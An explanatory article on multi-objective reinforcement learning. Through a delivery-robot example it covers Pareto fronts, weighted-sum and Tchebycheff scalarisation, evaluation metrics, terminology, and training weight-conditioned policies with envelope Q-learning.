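# Training reinforcement-learning agents to follow user preferences over conflicting objectives, with and without rewards

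## What does it mean to serve a user's preference when objectives conflict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number as a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a single number is a poor fit because the agent has several objectives, and doing better on one means doing worse on another. A delivery robot that drives faster drains its battery sooner. A chatbot that answers every question will sometimes help someone do harm. Users disagree about how to settle such trade-offs, and the same user may settle them differently from one day to the next. Much of the field's work therefore goes into agents that can behave in many ways and let the user choose among them.

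The same difficulty arises outside robotics and chatbots. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes the operator of a dammed lake. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator should store it through winter and spring, but people on the shore want the level low enough to avoid floods. On a wind farm, running the turbines for maximum power wears out their components.

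### From one reward to several

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

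Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10. Most environments and many policies involve chance, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over many runs. With only one reward signal, this ranks all policies, since for any two, either one has the higher expected return or they tie.

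The multi-objective version changes only the reward function in the list. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), this function produces a vector reward, with one number per objective. The policy's return vector is its expected total discounted reward, summed as before but separately for each objective. By convention, higher is better in every entry, so a cost is entered as a negative number or as a saving.

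Keeping the entries separate helps engineers understand an agent's behavior, even before they consider users' preferences. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot learned from a single reward, an engineer who asks why it did not swerve can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by, say, 3.451. With separate entries, the engineer can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The engineer can then decide whether the robot misjudged the danger or its designers penalized bumping the dog too heavily.

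Suppose now that a delivery robot has exactly three policies open to it and cannot mix them. Their return vectors, written as (speed, energy saving), are:

- A = (9, 1), which races between addresses and empties the battery
- B = (1, 9), which creeps along and uses almost nothing
- C = (4, 4), which does moderately on both

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the robot's three policies dominates another. A beats B on speed, 9 to 1, but loses on energy, 1 to 9. A also beats C on speed, 9 to 4, but loses on energy, 1 to 4, while B beats C on energy and loses on speed by the same scores. C would dominate a fourth policy scoring (3, 4), since it equals that policy on energy and beats it on speed, so no sensible user would want the fourth. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all undominated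 policies, and for this robot it contains the vectors of all three.

Dominance can discard bad policies, but it cannot choose among A, B and C. To choose, someone has to state how much extra energy they would use to gain speed. This is usually done with a scalarisation, a function that turns several objective values into one number to be maximised. The simplest is a weighted sum. The user supplies a weight vector, whose entries are non-negative, sum to one and state how much each objective counts. A policy's score is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of its return vector. A courier with an urgent parcel might choose (0.8, 0.2). A then scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, C scores 4 and B scores 2.6. If the weights are swapped, B wins with 7.4. C scores 4 whatever the weights are and never wins, even though it is on the Pareto front, so a weighted sum cannot select every policy on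 the front.

In this setting, serving a user's preference means something quite definite: given a weight vector, produce the behaviour with the highest weighted return.

### Why the weights may be unknown during training

An obvious objection to multi-objective methods is that, if a weight vector turns several rewards into one, we could fix the weights first and train on the combined reward as usual. Roijers and colleagues trace the strongest version of this view to Richard Sutton, whose "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

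Their answer depends largely on when the weights are known. Take a public transport system that has to keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost hours, and the operator pays for pollution in credits, so both objectives convert to money and the weights are meaningful. But the credits trade on an open market and their price changes daily, while computing a new plan for a large network may take far longer than a day. It is better for the operator to prepare a set of policies in advance that contains a best one for every possible price, then use the current day's price to choose which one to run.

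In other cases nobody can specify the weights. A new train line may speed up the network but block a beautiful view, and the planner may have no figure for the view's value. Roijers and colleagues concede that one could estimate it from the fall in nearby house prices. But they argue that specifying weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find harder than choosing between actual alternatives, and that this is harder still for a committee whose members want different things.

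Engineers who fix the weights early usually end up guessing. Hayes and colleagues describe how an engineer sets a large penalty for floods and a bonus for power, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the result seems acceptable. Outcomes don't change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power need not double the power. They cite two studies on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one reward covering both aims and got acceptable results. The later study tried several ways of combining the aims and found better policies than the earlier one.

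Weights can also change after deployment. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot whose user wants speed in an emergency and low energy use on a routine day.

These cases don't refute the reward hypothesis, since there may well be a single correct reward for each user at each moment. But that reward isn't known when the agent trains, and retraining once it is known may be too slow. The argument against fixing the weights before training is strongest when they keep changing, like the price of the credits, because no amount of care could determine them in advance. It is weaker for a single user who is merely unsure and has time to try a few settings.

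### Why not train one policy for each weighting?

The direct remedy is to train and keep a separate policy for each weight vector, but the number of vectors grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. In their robot-locomotion experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each method 3 million steps of experience per task, and one task, a simulated humanoid, had five objectives. At 3 million steps per policy, training one for each of the 1,001 weight vectors would take about 3 billion steps.

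Training a separate policy for each weight vector would repeat much of the same learning. As de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the best policies for two similar weight vectors often share much of their structure. For example, a robot has to learn to stay upright and steer whether its user gives speed a weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

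Hayes and colleagues compare two approaches on the dammed lake problem. They ran a single-objective algorithm 30 times, once for each of 30 randomly drawn weight vectors, and a related multi-objective algorithm just once. The multi-objective algorithm learns a probability distribution over the parameters of a small neural network, so each draw from the distribution is a new policy, and different draws make different trade-offs. Its policies were spread more evenly over the possible trade-offs than those from the 30 separate runs. The lake problem is very simple, with one number for the state and one for the action, so the result illustrates the saving in training runs but doesn't show how large it would be on a hard task.

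The main remedy in current work is a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes both the state and the weight vector as input. During training, the algorithm typically draws a new weight vector for each episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. After training, the user can supply a weight vector to get the corresponding behaviour without retraining, and can change the vector partway through an episode.

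### How researchers score the result

With one objective, the algorithm whose policy has the higher return is better. Algorithms that produce many behaviours need a different score, and three are common.

Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that a set of return vectors dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives it is an area. Each return vector is the far corner of a rectangle that starts at the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counting once. For the robot, take (0, 0) as the reference point and slice the covered region along the speed axis:

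- from speed 0 to 1, B's rectangle reaches highest, up to 9, which gives an area of 1 × 9 = 9
- from 1 to 4, C's reaches highest, up to 4, which gives 3 × 4 = 12
- from 4 to 9 only A's is left, with a height of 1, which gives 5 × 1 = 5

The total is 26. Without C it would be 17, so C contributes 9. The calculation uses no weight vector. A set scores well if its return vectors lie far from the reference point and spread across the trade-offs.

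Expected utility brings the user in. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, where MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. For each weight vector w, find the policy in the set with the highest weighted return, and then average those best scores over all the weight vectors that users might bring:

expected utility = average over w of [ max over policies π in the set of w · V(π) ]

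Here V(π) is the return vector of π, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. B is the best choice when the weight on speed is below one half, and A is the best choice above it. The best score falls in a straight line from 9 at either extreme to 5 in the middle, so if the robot's users are spread evenly over all weights from 0 to 1, the expected utility of the set is 7.

Achieved utility is the average weighted return when each weight vector is scored on the behaviour it actually produced. Write π_w for what the agent does when its input is w:

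achieved utility = average over w of [ w · V(π_w) ]

Achieved utility does not take a maximum over the learned behaviours; it scores the behaviour the agent actually produces for each weight. Suppose a weight-conditioned policy has learned behaviours A and B and should switch from B to A when the weight on speed reaches 0.5, but doesn't switch until 0.75. Its achieved utility is 6.5, while the expected utility of the set {A, B} is still 7. The half-point difference comes from users with weights between 0.5 and 0.75, who get B when they would prefer A. The two scores are equal only if almost every user gets the learned behaviour that is best for their weight.

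Papers use the names for these two quantities inconsistently. Hayes and colleagues use "expected utility metric" for the formula with the maximum, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues define expected utility the same way. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses "expected utility metric" for the formula without the maximum, which Chen and colleagues call "utility". Anyone comparing scores across these papers has to check which formula each one uses.

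### Two meanings of "preference", two meanings of "reward-free"

The vocabulary gets worse from here, because research on conflicting objectives draws on communities that grew up apart and use the same words.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a "preference" is a vector of weights that sets how much each objective counts. The objectives and their rewards are already given. In *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020), the agent's reward is the weighted sum of several reward functions specified in advance, and the "picky customer" may choose any weights. "Preference-free exploration" means that the agent explores before it receives the weights.

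Research on learning from human feedback uses "preference" to mean a comparison, a person's judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the environment supplies no reward, so a human overseer looks at two short segments of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. Language-model researchers adopted the idea, using two answers to the same prompt instead of two segments. A comparison contains no numbers and may concern only one objective. For example, "this answer is safer" doesn't specify how much safety should count against helpfulness. The terms "weight vector" and "comparison" avoid the ambiguity of "preference".

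The term "reward-free" is similarly ambiguous. In reinforcement-learning theory, it describes an agent that learns about its environment before it has seen any reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides this into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around the environment and records states and actions. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records alone. The approach is partly motivated by the common practice of repeatedly adjusting a reward and retraining, since good enough records would work for every version of the reward. It is fair to call this "reward-free training" as long as the term is used only in this sense.

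In work on language models, "reward-free" means trained without a separate reward model. The established method of training on comparisons is to first train a reward model, a network that learns from the comparisons to score answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the whole field into "reward-based" and "reward-free" methods, with direct preference optimisation as its main example of the latter.

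This kind of alignment still involves an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", derive it from how much more probable an answer is under the trained policy than under the original model. People's judgements also guide the training from its first step, whereas the agent in Jin and colleagues' work explores without any information about what people want. "Reward-model-free alignment" is therefore a more accurate name, though a clumsier one.

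Both senses of "reward-free" now appear in papers on the same problem. The locomotion study by Chen and colleagues has the term in its title because it adapts a method from the exploration tradition, although the adapted version uses the vector reward during training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, by a different group (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains language models on separate sets of comparisons for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a note to one of its tables defines "reward-free" as "no explicit reward model". The paper also uses "preference" in two senses, for the pairs of answers that people have compared and for the weights that a user puts on the objectives.

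## What can a weighted sum of objectives express, and what does it miss?

The delivery robot's policy C = (4, 4) is on the Pareto front, yet no weight vector makes it optimal. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on energy saving. Then A = (9, 1) scores 9w + (1 − w) = 8w + 1, and B = (1, 9) scores w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w. As w increases, A's score rises and B's falls. Both equal 5 at w = 0.5, so the better of the two always scores at least 5, while C always scores 4. By contrast, a policy worth (6, 6) would score higher than both A and B for every w between 0.375 and 0.625.

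Scoring by a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation, and every other rule is called nonlinear. If all users' priorities are linear, a system needs only a convex coverage set, not the whole Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues define this as a set of policies that includes at least one best policy for every weight vector, and in which each policy is best for some weight vector. For the robot, A and B are enough.

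A weighted sum may miss good policies, but *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if every weight is above zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. Any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This guarantee doesn't hold if a weight is zero. For example, with all the weight on speed, A ties with a policy worth (9, 0), which uses more energy without being faster.

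### Why papers disagree about the missing policies

Two published claims about whether linear scalarisation can select policies like C seem to conflict, but each is true of a different set of policies. De las Heras Molins and colleagues write that it cannot select policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto front, which are the dents where C lies. Chen and colleagues, who adapt a reward-free method to tasks with several objectives, write that linear scalarisation can reach any point on the front, and they cite a proof by Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

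So far the robot could run only A, B or C. If it can also toss a fair coin before each run, following A on heads and B on tails, its average return is (5, 5). A biased coin lets it reach any other point on the straight line from A to B. Since (5, 5) dominates C, C is no longer on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum no longer misses a Pareto-optimal choice by never selecting it.

The robot has to remember the result of that coin toss for the rest of the run. Lu and colleagues show that it doesn't need to. They consider stationary randomised policies, which choose each action with a probability that depends only on the current state, and prove that the return vectors of these policies form a convex set, so if two return vectors are achievable, every point on the line between them is too. Every Pareto-optimal return vector therefore maximises some weighted sum. Researchers had believed for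 more than a decade that these sets of return vectors were irregular in shape.

We can prove the result by counting visits. A policy's return vector depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Ignoring discounting for simplicity, suppose A passes a junction three times per run and always turns left, while B passes it once and turns right. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them then averages 1.5 left turns and 0.5 right turns per run. Now take a stationary policy that turns left there with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75 and sets its probabilities the same way in every other state. It takes each action in each state as often as the coin-tossing robot does, so it has the same return vector.

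The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every stationary policy is available. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the return vectors of that subset form a convex set.

Randomising is also unacceptable in some settings. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object if a doctor chose their medicine at random. A dam operator also shouldn't use a policy that might flood the town below, however good its other outcomes are. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the Pareto front can again have dents, and a weighted sum will miss the policies in them.

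### Why weights cannot pick a point on a flat front

Randomising between A and B puts (5, 5) on the robot's Pareto front, but a user still can't select it by setting w. B is best at every w below 0.5, and A is best at every w above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every point on the line between them ties with a score of 5. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the speed return jump from 1 to 9.

This holds beyond the example. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) studies problems with finitely many states and actions in which any state may be the starting one. In these problems, the achievable return vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The policies at two neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. A weight vector selects a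 single corner unless it is perpendicular to a flat piece of the front, in which case all points on that piece tie.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the front can't be reached in practice. Nobody knows the perpendicular weights in advance, and the slightest error in them makes a corner the best choice. Even with the right weights, an algorithm would return an arbitrary point on the flat piece. So every point on the front is best for some weights, as Chen and colleagues say, but it may be tied with other points.

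This does not harm a user whose priorities really are a weighted sum, because either A or B is at least as good for that user as any other option. It matters to users who adjust the weight and expect an intermediate value to give a result between A and B.

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose is to add a bonus to the reward for every objective. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere, multiplied by a constant α. They use entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the robot's only decision is whether to run A or B, and let p be the probability of A. Its score is

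p(8w + 1) + (1 − p)(9 − 8w) + αH(p)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy. Without the last term, the score is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end unless the line is level. The entropy term bends the line into an arch with a single peak at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(16w − 8)/α)).

With α = 1, the robot runs A half the time at w = 0.5, 69% of the time at w = 0.55 and 83% at w = 0.6, so its behavior changes gradually with w instead of jumping. Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, the bonus gives each vector of positive weights exactly one best return vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

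With the bonus, the agent no longer maximises exactly what the user asked for. With α = 4, a user who cares only about speed still gets the slow policy B on 12% of runs. The bonus also rewards running C if it is available. With α = 1 and w = 0.5, the robot would choose C 16% of the time and average about (4.8, 4.8), worse on both objectives than (5, 5). In tests on a simulated hopping robot, Lu and colleagues found that a larger α made training faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8, the largest value they tried.

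### Averages and single runs

The argument for dropping C assumed that the user cares about average returns. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a utility function u, which turns a vector of returns into one number. Let R be the vector of discounted totals from a single run, and let E stand for the average over runs:

- utility of the average return: u(E[R])
- average utility of single runs: E[u(R)]

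If u is a weighted sum, the utility of the average return equals the average utility of the individual returns. Otherwise the two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a user judges the robot by whichever objective comes out worse, so that u is the smaller of the two numbers, and each policy gives the same result every time it runs. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an average return of (5, 5), which has a utility of 5 and beats C's 4. But each run gives either (9, 1) or (1, 9), and this user values both at 1, while C gives 4 every time. If the user lives with the result of each run, C is therefore better than A, B or a coin toss between them.

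Which version applies depends on how people use the policy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times, so early days make up for late ones and the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be judged separately. The outcome of a medical treatment also has to be judged on its own if the patient will have it only once.

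The convexity theorem is about average returns, so it doesn't help users who judge single runs. Two policies with the same average returns can be worth very different amounts to them. Training is also harder, because standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward now and the value of what follows, and lets the agent ignore what it has already collected. For the user who cares about the worse objective, the agent needs to take past rewards into account. A robot that has been fast so far should start saving energy, and one that has saved energy should hurry, even if both are at the same junction with the same parcels left.

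### Scoring by the largest shortfall

For users who do judge averages, a nonlinear score, such as the worst objective's average return, can reach the middle of the front. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising this score reduces to a convex search for the weights that make the best achievable weighted return smallest. For the robot, the best weighted return is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is 5, which is also the worse return of the fair coin. The search therefore finds the right value, but everything from A to B ties at that weight, so the weight alone isn't enough to select the fair coin.

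Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation lets the user adjust the trade-off between objectives by setting weights. The designer picks a reference point at least as good as anything achievable on each objective, such as (10, 10) for the robot. A policy's shortfall on an objective is how far it falls below that point. The method multiplies each shortfall by the objective's weight and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

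With equal weights, A falls short by 1 on speed and 9 on energy, so its largest weighted shortfall is 4.5. B's is also 4.5. C falls short by 6 on both, which gives 3, so C is best if the robot can't randomise. The same is true for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. If the robot can randomise, the best point is where the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which on the line from A to B means a speed return of 10w. A weight of 0.5 gives (5, 5) and 0.6 gives (6, 4). Changing w has no further effect below 0.1, where the best point is B, or above 0.9, where it is A. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this kind of score.

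Plain Tchebycheff scoring has a weakness of its own. It looks only at the largest weighted shortfall, so at equal weights C = (4, 4) ties with a policy worth (4, 5), which dominates it. The score also has kinks where the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another, and this is awkward for algorithms that follow gradients. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the maximum with a softened version. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, write it as

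u(f, w) = −τ ln Σₖ exp( wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ) / τ )

where f is the return vector, I is the reference point, wₖ is the weight on objective k, and τ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the formula approaches the plain version. Every objective now counts at least a little, so any improvement raises the score. With τ = 1 and equal weights, (4, 4) scores −3.69 and (4, 5) scores −3.47, which breaks the tie in the right direction.

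Kubo and colleagues prove that each weight vector then has exactly one best return vector, which is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal return vector is best for some positive weights. They also prove that the best return vector is Lipschitz-continuous in the weights, meaning that it moves by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the weights move, so it never jumps. For the robot with τ = 1, the best speed return between A and B is 10w + ln(w/(1 − w)). Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises it from 4.86 to 5.14, whereas under the weighted sum it jumped from 1 to 9.

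The key to uniqueness is that maximising this score is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm. That sum is strictly convex, and a strictly convex function has only one lowest point on a convex set. The results rest on several assumptions:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards are discounted
- the agent has some chance of starting in any state
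- for the continuity result, the reference point is strictly better than anything achievable on every objective, and every weight is at least some fixed positive number δ

The return vector is unique, but several policies may achieve it. The bound on how fast this vector can change becomes very loose as τ or δ shrinks. The theorem describes exact solutions, which a neural network only approximates, usually with a reference point estimated from data.

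The experiments are encouraging, though the advantage over the weighted sum is clearer on hypervolume than on expected utility. Kubo and colleagues first solved a problem with four states and two actions for 100 weight vectors. The weighted sum found only corners, the entropy method of Lu and colleagues found points in between but with a bias, and smooth Tchebycheff covered the front more evenly. They then trained neural networks on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions and ranked six methods on each. Their main method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, against 4.25 for the weighted sum. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, and the margins of error overlapped. If expected utility averages over weighted sums, we should expect a small gap, because adding (5, 5) to a set that already contains A and B doesn't improve the best score for any weight.

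All of these methods score average returns, so a smooth Tchebycheff agent at w = 0.5 may still choose between A and B at random with equal probability. This does not help a user who needs a tolerable result on every run.

### When one objective always comes first

Some users want the safest policy and care about speed only when choosing between equally safe ones. This preference is called a lexicographic order because it ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. De las Heras Molins and colleagues write that linear weights cannot enforce such an order.

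In any one problem, some weight is high enough to make the right policy come out best, because the polytope has finitely many corners. But the weight needed depends on the gaps between policies. Suppose one policy has returns of 0.99 for safety and 5 for speed, and another has 0.98 and 9. The safer one scores higher if the weight on safety is above 4/4.01, or about 0.9975. If the gap in safety were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 0.99975. Designers rarely know these gaps before training, so they can't tell what weight they need.

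No weight ranks all policies correctly when safety comes first and speed only breaks ties. Randomised policies usually fill a region of objective space. For any weight on safety below 1, that region contains two policies where one is slightly safer but the other is fast enough to score higher. A weight of 1 also fails, because it ignores speed even when two policies are equally safe.

### What a weight means depends on the units

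A weight of 0.8 on speed sounds as if speed is four times as important as energy. It really means that the user would give up four units of energy saving for one unit of speed, and units are arbitrary. Suppose an engineer starts recording energy in units a tenth of the size, so that every energy number is ten times larger. The robot's behaviour hasn't changed, but A is now (9, 10) and B is (1, 90):

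| Weight on speed | Old units: A | Old units: B | New units: A | New units: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 9.05 | 5.45 |

The courier with the urgent parcel chose a weight of 0.8 and got the fast policy, but now gets the slow one, because the weight at which the policy switches from B to A has moved from 0.5 to about 0.91. To express the same trade-off as before, the courier would need a weight of about 0.976. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

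Tchebycheff scoring has the same problem, since shortfalls have units too. With the reference point rescaled to (10, 100), equal weights select B instead of (5, 5). Rescaling doesn't change which policies are on the Pareto front, because dominance compares each objective only with itself. Engineers can rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1 over the policies they have found, but then what a weight means depends on which policies those are. If someone later finds a much faster policy, the same weight represents a different trade-off.

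### What no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that for a large class of multi-objective tasks, if no weighted sum of the original rewards expresses the task, no other scalar Markovian reward does either. A scalar Markovian reward is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. It expresses a task if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as the task does, with the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor unchanged.

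Suppose a user of the robot that can randomise judges each policy by the worse of its two average returns. This user is indifferent between A and B, which both have a worse return of 1, but strictly prefers (5, 5). To give A and B the same value, a weighted sum must weight speed and energy equally, but then (5, 5) gets that value too. So no weighted sum expresses the task, and by the theorem no other scalar Markovian reward does either.

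Skalse and Abate show that a weighted sum also cannot express strict priorities or thresholds, such as "keep energy saving above 3, then maximise speed". The exceptions are cases where the priority or threshold makes no difference, for instance when every policy meets the threshold.

How much this theorem matters depends on its strict definition of "express", which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. If a reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, the problem would be trivial, since some reward does this for any deterministic stationary policy. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. That is a good reason, but a theorem about full rankings doesn't show that a scalar reward must lead to bad behaviour. Skalse and Abate leave open how much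 a user would lose by training on the nearest weighted sum.

A related result concerns single runs and applies even with one objective. Someone might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward produces such a curved version of another reward's return across all possible sequences of states and actions. A suitable reward can exist in an environment where many of those sequences never occur, but building it takes detailed knowledge of that environment.

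Both theorems assume the state is left unchanged. In a task that ends, a designer can avoid the single-run limit by adding the rewards collected so far to the state and giving one reward at the end, equal to the user's utility for the whole run. The agent then has many more states to learn about. For users who judge averages, Skalse and Abate suggest dropping the single reward. If the score is a differentiable function of the return vector, as smooth Tchebycheff is, an algorithm can follow its gradient directly.

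## How can one policy be trained for every weighting?

An algorithm that scores behaviour by a weighted sum can train a separate network for each policy it needs, such as A and B for the delivery robot, or it can train a single weight-conditioned policy.

### Keeping a set of separate policies

Prediction-guided evolution, usually called PG-MORL, keeps a population of policies and trains each on its own weighted reward. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026), it differs from a plain grid of weights by using a prediction model to guide which weight vectors to train on next. The algorithm archives every undominated policy it finds.

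Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022) report in *PD-MORL* that the archive for one simulated walking robot held 263 policies with 2.8 million parameters in total. They also object that the archive doesn't record which policy suits which weight vector. That is easy to fix, because anyone who has measured the policies' return vectors can work out which policy has the highest weighted return for any given weights. Choosing that policy gives the user the full expected utility of the set, which a weight-conditioned policy doesn't guarantee.

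The amount of experience needed for training is harder to reduce. In *Q-Pensieve*, Hung, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a separate policy for each of 19 weight vectors on two-objective robot tasks, using 1.5 million steps per policy, or 28.5 million in total. Their single weight-conditioned policy reached comparable or better return vectors with 1.5 million steps in total.

### Training one network, step by step

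The saving comes mainly from using each piece of experience many times. A typical algorithm has a critic, a network that takes a state s, an action a and a weight vector w, and predicts the return vector Q(s, a, w) that the agent will collect if it takes that action and then behaves as it should for w. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector at random and start an episode.
2. In each state, take the action whose predicted return vector has the highest weighted sum, with an occasional random action to explore.
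3. Store the state, the action, the vector reward and the next state in a memory known as a replay buffer.
4. Draw a batch of these stored transitions and a fresh batch of weight vectors, and pair every transition with every weight vector.
5. Update the critic on all the pairs.

The algorithm can pair old transitions with new weights because a transition records what the environment did, and the environment doesn't depend on the user's weights. Suppose the robot takes the ring road while serving a user with a weight of 0.8 on speed, and receives the vector reward (2, −1), which is worth 1.4 to this user. The same reward is worth −0.7 to a user with a weight of 0.1 on speed. If the algorithm had stored only 1.4, it could not have calculated the second user's value.

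Reuse also corrects an imbalance in the data. Basaklar and colleagues point out that a robot walking slowly to save energy falls less often, so its episodes last longer and the buffer fills with slow walking. Pairing each transition with random weights gives every weight vector a share of the updates, but it can't supply data on fast running if the robot has never run fast.

### Envelope Q-learning

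Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, combined this procedure with a new rule for updating the critic, which they called envelope Q-learning. In Q-learning with one objective, the critic's target for an action is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, averaged over possible next states:

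target = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The obvious extension to vector rewards treats each weight vector separately. It finds the next action with the highest weighted score and uses that action's predicted return vector:

target(w) = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximises w · Q(s′, a′, w)

Envelope Q-learning searches over weight vectors as well as actions:

target(w) = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* together maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

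The update scores behaviours using the user's weight vector w, and uses w′ only to identify a behaviour. Q(s′, a′, w′) predicts the return vector if the agent continues to behave as it currently would for w′. If that behaviour scores better under w than the one the network has learned for w itself, the update should use its predicted return vector.

Suppose that early in training the network has learned both of the robot's good behaviours but matched them to the wrong weights. It predicts B = (1, 9) for a user who puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and A = (9, 1) for a user who puts 0.2 on it. The separate update for the first user considers only B, which scores 2.6, so training must find A again. The envelope update also considers A, which scores 7.4, and builds the target from it immediately. Searching every possible w′ would take too long, so in practice the algorithm searches the weight vectors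 in the current batch.

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two critics by the largest difference in weighted score, w · Q(s, a, w), over all states, actions and weight vectors. Their main theorem says that repeated envelope updates reduce the distance to the optimal critic to zero from any starting point. To see why, let U(s, w) be the highest score under w of any prediction in state s, whatever its label. One update changes it to

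new U(s, w) = max over a of [ w · r + γ U(s′, w) ]

again averaged over next states. This is ordinary single-objective Q-learning with the reward w · r, so the error in U shrinks by a factor of γ each round. With γ = 0.9, it falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

The paper also states a stronger result, that one update multiplies the distance between any two critics by at most γ. This is false for some pairs. For example, two critics could both predict (4, 4) everywhere except at a weight of 0.5, where one predicts (5, 5) and the other (9, 1). Both of these predictions score 5 at that weight, so the distance between the critics is zero. But for a user with a weight of 0.8 on speed, the next update uses (5, 5) from one critic, which scores 5, and (9, 1) from the other, which scores 7.4, so the distance grows. Convergence still holds because the argument about U doesn't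 depend on the stronger result.

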